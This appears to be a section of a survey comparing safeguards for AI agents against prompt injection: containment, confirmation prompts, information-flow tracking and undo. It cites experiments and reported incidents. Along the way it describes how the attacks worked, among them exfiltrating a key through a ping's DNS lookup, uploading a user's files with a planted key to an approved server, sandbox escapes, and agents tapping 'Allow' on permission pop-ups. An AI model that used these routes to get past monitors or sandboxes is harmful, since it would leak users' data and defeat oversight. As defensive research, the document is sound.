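*From Observations to Authorized Actions* (Ahn and Lee, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on operating-system safeguards. Ahn and Lee modified Android to record which apps an agent had recently read and to use that record to decide whether the agent could act. Ordinary Android has no such check. The agent read the screen through the accessibility service and sent messages by calling an AppFunction in a test chat app.

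If the agent had read an untrusted app in the last 60 seconds, the monitor held back any action with a side effect unless the user had confirmed it. It always allowed reading. Ahn and Lee compared the monitor with a warning label that marked outside text for the model, and with a gate that required confirmation before every action with a side effect. They mostly used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is easy to deceive.

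| Safeguard | Attacker's messages that went through | Legitimate messages that went through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 9 of 9 |
| Warning label for the model | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Confirmation gate, with nobody confirming | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Monitor, with sources and approvals supplied by the test software | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Monitor using Android's own record, with nobody confirming (two models) | 0 of 19 | 0 of 20 |

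The label had the advantage of stopping the attack without needing the user's approval, but it worked only by influencing the model, which never chose the attacker's message in that test. When the researchers reworded the planted text in four ways, the attack succeeded despite the label in ten, ten, three and five of ten trials. They tested the gate and the monitor against the first rewording, with the monitor again relying on sources supplied by the test software. The model chose the attacker's message every time, and neither safeguard let it through. This is good evidence for Apple's preference for deterministic safeguards, although the trials were few and the model was weak.

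In the last row, where Android supplied the record itself, the monitor stopped every attack, but it also stopped every harmless message that the agent tried to send after reading outside content. Legitimate messages went through in the row above because the test software had marked them as already approved. In practice, the monitor would have to keep asking the user for approval. It also held back an unrelated task because the task began within 60 seconds of the agent reading an untrusted app.

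A stricter rule against using any outside information would do still more damage. Ahn and Lee picked out sensitive details, such as recipients and amounts, from the correct solutions to AgentDojo's tasks. Of 81 such details, 44 appeared in the agent's surroundings but not in the user's request. For example, one user wanted to invite the same people who had been invited to an earlier meeting, and the agent could learn their names only from the calendar. With a narrower definition of a sensitive detail, the count was 25 of 57.

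The monitor can also miss an attack. It sorts whole apps into trusted and untrusted, so if the email app is trusted, a stranger's email is too. On the Android versions the researchers examined, the accessibility service identified the app displaying a piece of text but not the website it came from, so the monitor could not distinguish an advertisement embedded in a web page from the page around it.

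In a second prototype, a modified browser passed on the origin of each piece of text. The system could then share a selection from an approved site and refuse an otherwise valid request to share one from another site. The researchers ran each case once and simulated the user's approval, so the result shows little more than that the method is feasible.

These findings are relevant to Apple's Risk Evaluation, which seems to depend partly on what Siri has recently read. Apple presumably uses a finer rule than this monitor's, because a rule that coarse would make Siri ask for confirmation almost every time someone read a message and wanted to answer it.

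Five leading models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5, never chose the attacker's message in 49 to 59 trials each, so the researchers had little to measure. A safeguard outside the model matters most when such a model does fail, but those failures are rare and small experiments seldom capture them.

### Getting out of the container

Containment can fail because a program escapes from its container or because the policy allows the harmful action. Rubrik Zero Labs found that a malicious document could lead Microsoft 365 Copilot to break out of the cloud sandbox where it runs code. That sandbox is separate from both MXC and the agent workspace. Lagonsin (2026), in *Windows 11 sandbox flaw lets attackers escape with one click*, reported a Windows flaw, not specific to agents, that let a program with restricted rights gain more access after one click by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw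 in October 2025.

AI models are also getting better at finding such flaws, hence the micro-VMs that Microsoft plans.

An attacker does not need to escape containment if the policy is too broad, and Microsoft admitted that some policies in the MXC preview were. Each developer decides which files and connections to allow, so attack success rates from a browser or a phone cannot show how common such policies are on Windows.

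### How strong the evidence is for each safeguard

None of the studies cited here directly compares operating-system limits with app-side safeguards. Ahn and Lee come closest, but their modified Android and their chat app carried out the check together. The system supplied a record of what the agent had read, and the app refused any request whose record did not meet the policy. The experiment shows that the two can work together, but it cannot show which mattered more.

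There is more evidence on filters and safeguards inside the model than on other safeguards, and it supports using them only as a first layer. In some settings, training has made crude attacks almost always fail. But attacks often succeed when they involve coding skills or pursue goals close to the user's own, so training alone doesn't justify giving an agent access to irreplaceable files.

The experiments on confirmation support only the conclusion that a check outside the model reliably holds an action back until it receives approval, even when the model has chosen the attacker's action. The notification attack on Gemini shows that the approval has to come through a channel the planted text cannot influence. No person answered a question in Ahn and Lee's tests, so they don't show whether people would have approved the attacker's message.

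The case for containment rests mainly on reasoning and on long experience with ordinary software. A limit on which files an agent can access holds however thoroughly an attacker has deceived it, unless the agent escapes the container or gets another program to act for it. This is a stronger guarantee than any success rate measured on a model. But none of these experiments compared the harm done by the same deceived agent with and without an MXC container, so the size of the benefit in everyday use is unknown.

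App-side safeguards have the least experimental support here. The benchmarks generally leave out protections such as a bank's fraud check or a shop's spending limit, and count an attack as successful once the agent takes the attacker's action. Their attack success rates may therefore overstate real users' losses in banking and shopping, but may be about right for a small app with no checks of its own. A fair comparison would give the same agent the same tasks and planted text, first with a container, then with a system prompt, then with a check on the service's server. It would count both the harm and the legitimate tasks that each safeguard prevented.

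## Whether the operating system can tell a harmful action from a permitted one

A container can work as designed while a deceived agent inside it does serious harm. If a user lets an agent read the Documents folder and send email, the agent can send the wrong document to the wrong person without crossing any boundary, because the user granted both permissions. This is probably the most serious objection to containment, and a stronger container would not solve the problem.

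The survey *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) distinguishes permissions, which a system can enforce, from intent alignment, which aims to make an agent's actions follow the user's goals and values. Permission to send email covers every message the agent might write, though the user may have had only one in mind.

Even strong supporters of outside enforcement accept that this gap exists. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that designers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce security around it. But an agent's job changes with every request, so someone or something has to translate each one from everyday language into exact rules. A system can enforce those rules perfectly even if they don't match what the user meant. The researchers consider checking for that match an open problem.

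### Tidying a folder and arranging a repair

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy the Downloads folder and arrange a repair for a broken washing machine. The folder holds old installers, the machine's warranty and a repair guide from a website the user has forgotten. The agent opens the guide to see what it is, and the last page contains hidden instructions to do something else. The user has given the agent access to their folders, email and a repair-booking site, and is signed in to their bank in the browser.

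The table compares how five safeguards would handle five actions that the hidden text might cause. The first four safeguards are modelled on the agent account in Microsoft's 2025 preview, Siri's automatic check, Gemini's screen automation and Alexa+. The fifth is whatever check the receiving app or service makes. No single product could do the whole job (Alexa+ doesn't tidy folders on a computer), so each entry describes what would happen if an agent under that safeguard attempted the action. Entries marked D follow from the company's documentation, and those marked I are inferred from how the safeguard works.

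| Action | Agent account | System confirmation of declared actions | Supervised screen agent | Spoken confirmation | App-side safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the warranty from Downloads | Allows it, because the agent may change files there (D) | More likely to ask, because deletion is a risky side effect (D) | The user may notice, if watching (I) | An add-on must ask before deleting (D) | A bin or an older version may bring the file back (I) |
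| Read browser passwords stored outside the permitted folders | Refuses (D) | Does not apply to an ordinary file read (I) | Android keeps the assistant out of the browser's files (D) | Has no access to the computer's files (I) | A password manager can require a fingerprint (I) |
| Email a tax return to a stranger | Allows it, if the agent can use the user's email (I) | More likely to ask, because the action sends data out (D) | Aims to ask before sending (D) | Refuses, because Alexa+ emails only the user's contacts (D) | Can warn about a new recipient or delay the message (I) |
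| Book the wrong repair | Allows it (I) | Asks only if the booking is a declared action that the system rates as risky (I) | Leaves the final step to the user, by design (D) | Asks the user to confirm or edit the request (D) | Can confirm in writing and accept a cancellation (I) |
| Transfer money from the user's bank | Allows it, if the agent can use the bank's website (I) | Asks only about a declared action, so it misses the website (I) | Hands payment over to the user, by design (D) | An add-on must ask before a payment (D) | Can check the payee, limit the amount or delay the transfer (I) |

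The agent account blocks only one of the five actions, reading the browser's saved passwords, because browsers keep them outside the six folders that Microsoft lets agents open. But the limit applies to folders regardless of their contents, so an agent with access to Documents can read a list of passwords that the user keeps there in a text file.

Windows allows the other actions because it can't distinguish them from legitimate ones. When the agent deletes an old installer and then the warranty, the same account performs the same operation in the same folder. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes another case, in which an agent writes to a file it is allowed to change but takes the content from a memory that an attacker has corrupted. A check on system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, can't detect that anything is wrong.

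Asking the user to confirm an action works better when the harm depends on what the action means. A user who sees or hears that their tax return is about to go to an unknown address has good reason to refuse. But the entries marked D describe designs, and some of those designs depend on the model. Gemini can ask for confirmation before sending a message only if it recognises that it is about to send one.

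Booking the wrong repair, a case of what Apple calls data poisoning, is harder to catch because the user expects to be asked about a repair. To notice the error, they have to remember which company they wanted, or at least spot an odd price. Similarly, Google lists a changed delivery address among the things planted text might cause in an app that Gemini is operating.

Alexa+ would stop the email to the stranger differently from the other confirmations, because Amazon limits which people the assistant can email, much as Windows limits which folders an agent can open. This limit is closer to what the user cares about than a limit on folders, and it works even if nobody is listening. But it would also stop Alexa+ from emailing a repair company that isn't among the user's contacts.

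All the app-side entries are inferences because each app or service chooses its own checks. A bank has much more information for judging an action than an email service does. A tax return sent to a new accountant looks the same to an email service as one sent to a thief. Containment works best for limiting what an agent can reach, while confirmation and app-side safeguards are better for judging what a permitted action would do.

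### When the permitted service is the leak

Network limits can prevent some of the harm that file limits allow. If a developer's policy lets the agent connect only to the user's email provider and the repair site, the agent can still read the tax return, but it can't upload it to a server the attacker runs.

However, the agent could email the tax return to the attacker. A list of permitted servers can't distinguish that email from a genuine one to the repair company, because both would go through the same provider. If the repair site had a box for describing the fault, the agent could also paste private text into it and send it to a company the attacker controls.

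Docker, which makes software for running programs in containers, warns in its documentation that its network filter restricts which domains an agent can connect to but doesn't inspect what the agent sends. An agent with access to all of github.com, where programmers share code, could therefore publish private data there.

Even a command that seems to send nothing can leak data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown servers, but it ran ping without asking. Ping tests whether another computer is responding, and it first has to look up that computer's name. The attacker hid instructions in a code file for the agent to read a secret key and ping a name containing it. Looking up that name sent the key to a server the attacker controlled.

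The researchers analysed eleven attacks on real agents and concluded that all of them involved a failure to control where information went. They chose the cases themselves, so this doesn't show how common such failures are. But it suggests that limiting access leaves much of the problem unsolved, since a sandbox only determines whether an agent can get information in the first place.

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Microsoft researchers, explains why a better list of permitted sites wouldn't be enough. An agent can usually fetch a public web page safely, unless the page's address contains confidential text. A fixed list that always allows the site or always blocks it is therefore "either insecure or too restrictive".

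### What can be undone

If a system can't recognise a harmful action in advance, it may still be able to reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. Someone must have saved that state in full. Whoever is responsible for the recovery must be able to restore it without anyone else having to act. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

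The deleted warranty can meet all three conditions if it is in the bin, but an agent that deletes a file with a typed command usually bypasses the bin. Windows also keeps a separate Recycle Bin for each account, so a file that the agent account deletes might not appear in the user's bin.

*Parallax* (2026) proposes a more dependable approach, where the system saves a copy of the affected file, setting or database before every destructive action. Nobody would have to decide whether the action was harmful. An operating system is well placed to make these copies because it handles every change to the disk, including changes made by apps that have no undo.

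But restoring an old version can cause new damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of recovering a text file after an agent had changed it, including cases where someone else had since edited it. Restoring the whole saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. Merging the versions preserved that work when the edits were in different paragraphs, but left the conflict for someone to settle when they overlapped. A button that returned the user's folders to their state at noon could therefore erase everything the user had written that afternoon.

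Email is much harder to take back. An unsend button usually delays sending by a few seconds, so it helps only someone who notices the problem almost at once. Waghmare and Sufi put deliberate disclosure to outsiders in the most serious of their five classes, even if the sender can delete the message later.

Cancelling the repair would compensate for the mistake without fully reversing it. *POLAR* (2026) describes agent systems that borrow the saga, a database method from 1987 that pairs each step with a compensating step. If a long task fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. An agent that booked a repair could likewise store the instruction for cancelling it. But the repair company might charge a fee, and it might already have turned away another customer. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classes an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if the compensation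 costs too much, so a booking that is free to cancel on Monday could be effectively irreversible by Thursday.

A device can restore its own files because it controls the disk. A sent email, a repair booking and a bank transfer are recorded on systems it doesn't control, so it can only ask those services to reverse them, as the user could. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found that few systems could reverse actions an agent had taken based on bad information, and even fewer could undo outside effects such as payments.

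An operating system could ask for confirmation only before actions that nobody can undo, but it would need to know which actions those are. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol. Their draft ratings put 333 in the class for reading and 115 of the other 203 in the most serious class. When Sufi reviewed a sample with the help of AI suggestions, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it, which can't be determined from a tool's name and description.

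### Tracking where data came from

People who favour operating-system limits can reasonably reply that an operating system can record where data came from and restrict where it goes, even if it doesn't understand what a tax return is. This approach, usually called information-flow control, would allow a rule such as "after the agent has read this folder, it may not send anything out", which depends on two actions together. *ContractWarden* (2026) points out that common Linux sandboxing tools such as AppArmor and Landlock don't automatically express rules of this kind, because they control access to each resource separately.

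In the version that Kim and colleagues use, every piece of data has a label that records whether it comes from a trusted source and who may read it. Anything made from several pieces of data takes on the restrictions of them all. If Ann, Ben and Cleo may read one document, and Ben, Cleo and Dan may read another, only the people on both lists may read a summary of the two:

{Ann, Ben, Cleo} ∩ {Ben, Cleo, Dan} = {Ben, Cleo}

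Similarly, one untrusted source makes the whole summary untrusted. An integrity rule permits an action only if everything that influenced the decision came from trusted sources. A confidentiality rule allows data to be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

Flowsh applies these rules to an agent's shell commands on Linux.

1. The command starts in a sandbox with a label that reflects what the agent has already read.
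2. Flowsh monitors which files the command opens and which servers it gets data from, and adds their restrictions to the label.
3. Before a network request leaves, Flowsh checks the label against the destination. If the request would break a rule, Flowsh doesn't send it, and the agent can ask the user to approve another attempt.
4. Flowsh keeps changes to files in a separate layer. When the command ends, it applies them if the rules allow, and otherwise asks the user to accept or reject them together.

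Flowsh treats files and network requests differently because it can discard a file change it has held back, but it can't recall data once a server has received it. It also stores labels with the files, so a new conversation doesn't erase the record that a document came from an untrusted site.

In the repair example, only the user may read the tax return, and the agent has already opened an untrusted guide. Flowsh would block an attempt to send the return to a stranger because it would break both rules. The operating system would have enough information to stop the attack without interpreting the document.

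Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked the user about any action it couldn't guarantee was safe. On 17 office-type tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. When nobody was available to approve actions, none of 19 prompt-injection attacks succeeded, even when the researchers gave the attacker full control of the model's output. This is strong evidence that an operating system can enforce more than a fixed list of folders and sites, but the tests covered agents that use a shell, not agents that tap and click.

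#### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and Fides, apply similar ideas inside the agent's own program. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), Fides enforces labels for trust and confidentiality as the agent runs, while CaMeL separates the agent's plan from the data it handles. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes the two-model arrangement that CaMeL builds on. One model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted data directly. The other reads that data but can't call tools and can only return values, such as a date or a file type.

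With this arrangement, the planning model could write the steps for tidying the folder and booking the repair before the reading model opened the guide, so the hidden text couldn't add a step that emails the tax return. But the plan has to include some choices, such as deleting a file if it is junk. If the hidden text causes the reading model to label the warranty as junk, the agent deletes it while following its plan exactly.

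*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) shows that agents that operate a screen are vulnerable to an attack it calls branch steering. An attacker can add a fake button to a page so that the agent takes a dangerous path already in its plan. Checking that the agent follows its plan doesn't stop the attack, because the agent is still following it.

#### Where the tracking breaks down

Language models make origins hard to trace because they process everything in their context together. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) identifies two difficulties. A model can paraphrase, summarise or translate an attacker's text, so the words in its output no longer match the source. The attacker's text can also influence which tool the model chooses without any of it appearing in the request to that tool.

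A cautious system must therefore treat everything the model produces after reading untrusted text as untrusted. The user's own booking would probably need approval too, because it sends a home address to an outside company after the agent has opened the guide. Ahn and Lee's modified Android had the same drawback, as it held back harmless messages along with the attacker's.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a simpler rule that doesn't track each piece of data. Once an agent has read anything, the rule treats every action that could send data out as irreversible unless someone has approved the destination. They applied it to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It would have required approval before the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace to a particular action, compared with 18 for a rule based only on whether an action reads or writes. It would have caught the other 11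 only because it treats a request for a web page as a possible leak.

The simpler rule added only nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs. But the read-or-write rule had already produced 1,895, so the total was still about 1.6 requests per run. Tracking origins more precisely could reduce that number, but it would make the system more complicated.

Tracking also has gaps, and *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that the guarantee "holds only where the tracking reaches". Flowsh can keep a label on a file on the user's disk, but the label is unlikely to survive if the agent uploads the file to a website and another device downloads it. Someone also has to assign the first labels. Windows and macOS already mark many downloaded files as coming from the internet, which would help with the repair guide. They have no similar way to tell a private file in Documents from a recipe the user would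 happily share.

Even perfect tracking wouldn't show which repair company to book. The agent has to read companies' websites and customers' reviews to choose one, and strangers wrote nearly all of that text. The system could report that a stranger's words had influenced the choice, but not whether a satisfied customer or a paid reviewer wrote them.

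## Whether people notice what they are asked to confirm

When a network request would break one of Flowsh's rules, the user can still approve another attempt. Siri, Gemini and Alexa+ also ask the user to approve some of their riskiest actions. These safeguards work only if the user reads the question, understands it and refuses when something is wrong. People had been answering security prompts on phones and computers for years before agents arrived, and researchers found that most paid little attention to them.

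### Permission screens before agents

In 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions once, just before installation, and users could accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both studies, 17 per cent of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Of the laboratory participants, 42 per cent didn't know permissions existed.

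The survey also asked what three permissions would let an app do, and only 3 per cent of respondents got all three right. The test was strict, since respondents had to know, for example, whether permission to read a calendar also lets an app change it. However, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe in detail a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation.

Windows users had similar trouble with User Account Control, which prompts for approval before a program gets administrator rights. Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov studied 45 users for *Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?* (2010) and found that 69 per cent did not use the feature correctly. All 45 worked in an administrator account, where by default users can answer the prompt with a click, while a standard account requires an administrator's password.

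An agent's question about one message to one person should be easier to judge than Android's list of everything an app might ever do. But Android showed that list only once per app, while an agent can ask dozens of questions in an afternoon.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

The most detailed figures come from Claude Code, which originally asked users for permission before changing files or running most commands. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93 per cent of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 per cent.

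A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless. Anthropic contrasts the approval rate with the 39 per cent of Claude's plans that users reject, but people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

A better test uses a request that everyone should refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor run one with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

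The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had nothing of their own to lose and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a reason to publish a result that made the prompts look bad, since it was replacing them with auto mode, in which another model checks each action. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Still, if real developers rejected three times as many of the dangerous commands as the testers did, they would approve more than half of them.

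Many users have also bypassed some or all of the permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without confirmation. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks turned off.

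Approving out of habit also creates a problem for any system that learns from past answers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If a user approves 20 deletions in a row because they are tired, an assistant that learns from those answers may wrongly stop asking about deletions.

Nearly all of these people could at least understand a command. Anthropic does not expect this of office workers, who may not know that a line of symbols will delete every temporary file in a folder. For Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, Anthropic therefore relies mainly on a virtual machine that limits which files the agent's code can reach.

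### Watching an agent use a screen

People who supervise an agent in a browser don't have to read commands, but they can still miss its mistakes. In the first of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people worked with Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that operates web pages. One task involved ticket prices at an aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a youth price that it couldn't find. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer.

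Another participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart in the browser held only two. The mistake was trivial, but it shows the danger of checking an agent's work by reading the agent's own account.

The researchers then designed a clearer display, which listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve other people used both versions to judge finished tasks. They were right 77 per cent of the time with the new display and 73 per cent with the old one, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. But when they accepted a bad result, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the old one. A list of green check marks may reassure people without helping them find errors.

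*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes the same overconfidence among 36 people who completed programming tasks with an agent. The agent sometimes produced defects that caused no visible failure. The researchers used eye tracking and activity logs to compare what people looked at with what they concluded. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

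Live supervision helps to some extent. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes that are already ticked. The agent avoided more of these designs when a person was watching and could intervene, but supervising it also narrowed people's attention and added to their mental effort. Gemini's live view on Android could have the same effect, because it shows the user exactly where the agent is working.

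People notice least when the agent itself is working against them. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues tested 303 participants in scenarios where an attacker had compromised their agent, and only 8.6 per cent perceived the deception. Specialists were more susceptible in some scenarios from their own fields.

### What makes a prompt easier to judge

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on the wording of confirmation prompts. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks whether it may send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request alone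 that they should refuse.

The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the prompt, 20 to each. Every participant made 12 decisions, six of them about harmful requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
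| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to state the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the last version, the prompt showed the user that the attachment came from the raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user could then compare this with the instruction to send only totals.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of arranging those facts around the consequence is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with this arrangement than with the full log, but plausible values ranged from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each version.

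The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the short one. Few people would spend half a minute on each of a hundred questions a day. Half the requests in the experiment were harmful, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Someone who sees one harmful request a year would probably do worse.

Prompts should also be rare. Apple aims for this by prompting users only when the system rates an action as risky. The decline among Anthropic's testers suggests that rarity matters, but the experiment did not compare people who received many prompts with similar people who received few in the same amount of time, so the testers may instead have been tired from long sessions.

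The operating system, not the agent, should display the question and take the details from the action it is about to carry out. Otherwise, planted text may influence both the question and the answer, as it could in the notification attack on Gemini. Hossain and colleagues took their details from a monitor that recorded what the agent did, but they did not compare this with using the agent's own description. Accurate details are not always enough, because a listener can mishear the date even when Alexa+ reads it out correctly.

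For the most serious actions, such as emptying a bank account, the system could require a fingerprint or make the user type something. A click is weak confirmation, partly because the agent may click the button itself. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how phone agents responded to an out-of-place permission pop-up. During a calendar task, an agent using Gemini tapped "Allow" in all 14 trials, one using Doubao in 9 of 14, and one using a GPT model in 7 of 14. During a music task, the Doubao and GPT agents never allowed the same pop-up, but the Gemini agent did in 6 of 9 trials. An agent that operates the screen could also approve its own payment if the system let it reach the confirmation button.

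An agent can't supply a fingerprint, but it can type an answer unless the system blocks its input while the question is on screen. However, a user who has to type the payee's name must at least look at it, whereas touching a sensor can become as automatic as clicking. None of these experiments tested fingerprints or typed answers, so the case for both still rests on reasoning.

### A calculation with invented numbers

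Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. The system asks for confirmation before 90 per cent of the harmful ones, and users refuse 30 per cent of those requests. These numbers are invented.

With confirmation alone, the user sees 9 of the 10 harmful actions and refuses 2.7 of them on average:

10 − (10 × 0.9 × 0.3) = 7.3 harmful actions get through

With containment alone, suppose the limits block 60 per cent of harmful actions:

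10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4 get through

If the two safeguards fail independently, confirmation stops the same share of those 4 as it did of the original 10:

4 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.3) = 2.92 get through

Containment leaves fewer harmful actions than confirmation here only because of the chosen rates. If users refused 70 per cent of the prompts, confirmation alone would leave 3.7, slightly fewer than containment.

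The assumption of independence is probably too generous. Containment misses harmful actions the agent has permission to take, such as emailing the wrong accountant, and these also look the most ordinary to the user. If people refused only 10 per cent of prompts about such actions, 3.64 would get through instead of 2.92.

Anthropic's experiment provides an example of this overlap, although the other safeguard was auto mode instead of a container. Testers refused 14.6 per cent of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked (137 of 937), but only 5.2 per cent of those it allowed (6 of 116), where human review was most needed.

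Combining the two safeguards can also let more harmful actions through than confirmation alone. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent act freely within set limits and asks the user when it tries to go outside them, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). In the invented example, such a sandbox would ask the user about the 6 harmful actions it would otherwise block. If users still refused only 30 per cent, they would approve 4.2 of them. The other 4 would go through without a prompt because they are within the limits, for a total of 8.2.

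Users would have to say no to more than 45 per cent of those questions to bring the total below 7.3. A container that grants no exceptions brings it to 4, no matter how tired the user is.

### Whether fewer questions get better answers

Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 per cent. People who favour containment can argue that users will refuse more often when they are asked so few questions. The remaining prompts should also be more informative, since an attempt to leave the sandbox is less routine than another edit to a project file. But Anthropic has not reported whether users judge these prompts any better.

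An experiment with a different way of reducing prompts gives some reason for doubt (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). In it, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email and travel. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

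One group had to approve every action. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. These rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group with rules also blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions, a difference of 20.1 percentage points after adjustment.

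Most of the unwanted actions went ahead because someone approved them. When the assistant asked about an unwanted action, people with rules said yes 66.8 per cent of the time, compared with 40.3 per cent in the group that decided on each action individually. For reading private messages, the rates were 73.9 and 35.3 per cent. The two groups nevertheless felt about equally in control.

The comparison of approval rates is not entirely fair, because people who had chosen "never" for private data were not asked about it again. Yan also recruited some participants later and put them all in the group with rules, although the main result was similar without them. The experiment doesn't show why people with rules approved more. Perhaps they assumed that any request that still reached them after they had set up the rules was reasonable.

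Yan's study shows that fewer prompts are not enough by themselves to make people stricter. However, the study used rules rather than containment such as a sandbox, and nothing real was at stake. A sandbox removes prompts about actions that can do only limited damage, so people may have better reasons to refuse the prompts that remain.

### Moving the decision earlier

Critics can also object that containment only makes the user's decision happen sooner. Anthropic's documentation describes a sandbox as boundaries defined "upfront", in place of a question about each command. Someone still has to choose those boundaries, and a person who gives an agent the whole Documents folder to avoid interruptions could be approving thousands of later actions without seeing them.

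Android's old installation screen asked for an early decision of this kind, and few people read it. People also don't seem eager to decide in advance. Yan's participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. In the simulation, a "never" rule for private data would have blocked two unwanted actions and no useful ones, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Participants didn't know what the assistant would later request, so choosing "ask" was reasonable, but their protection then depended on their later answers.

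Even experts can allow more than they intend. Claude Cowork's network filter had Anthropic's own servers on its approved list, because Cowork can't work without them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could supply both hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude then used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account, and the filter didn't block the upload because it went to an approved address.

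Anthropic fixed the flaw by rejecting any request that did not carry the session's own credentials. The fix is also a good answer to part of the objection. A product's maker can have experts consider a decision early, and one correction protects everyone who uses the updated product. A user who refuses a prompt normally protects only themselves, and may get the same prompt again an hour later.

The objection is strongest against broad permissions that users grant to avoid being asked, and much weaker against narrow limits. Claude Cowork, for example, can let an agent read and change the files in a folder but not delete them, so there is no need to ask about deletions there. Setting a permission to "always allow" also ends the questions, but it lets the deletions go ahead.

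Narrow limits take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but demanding, because someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation. In their article on Azure SRE Agent, the Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal favor keeping human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences, but warn that a person who must approve every meaningful action is still operating the system "one click at a time". Users and developers who tire of this work can widen the limits, much as Claude Code's users did with their rules for Python.
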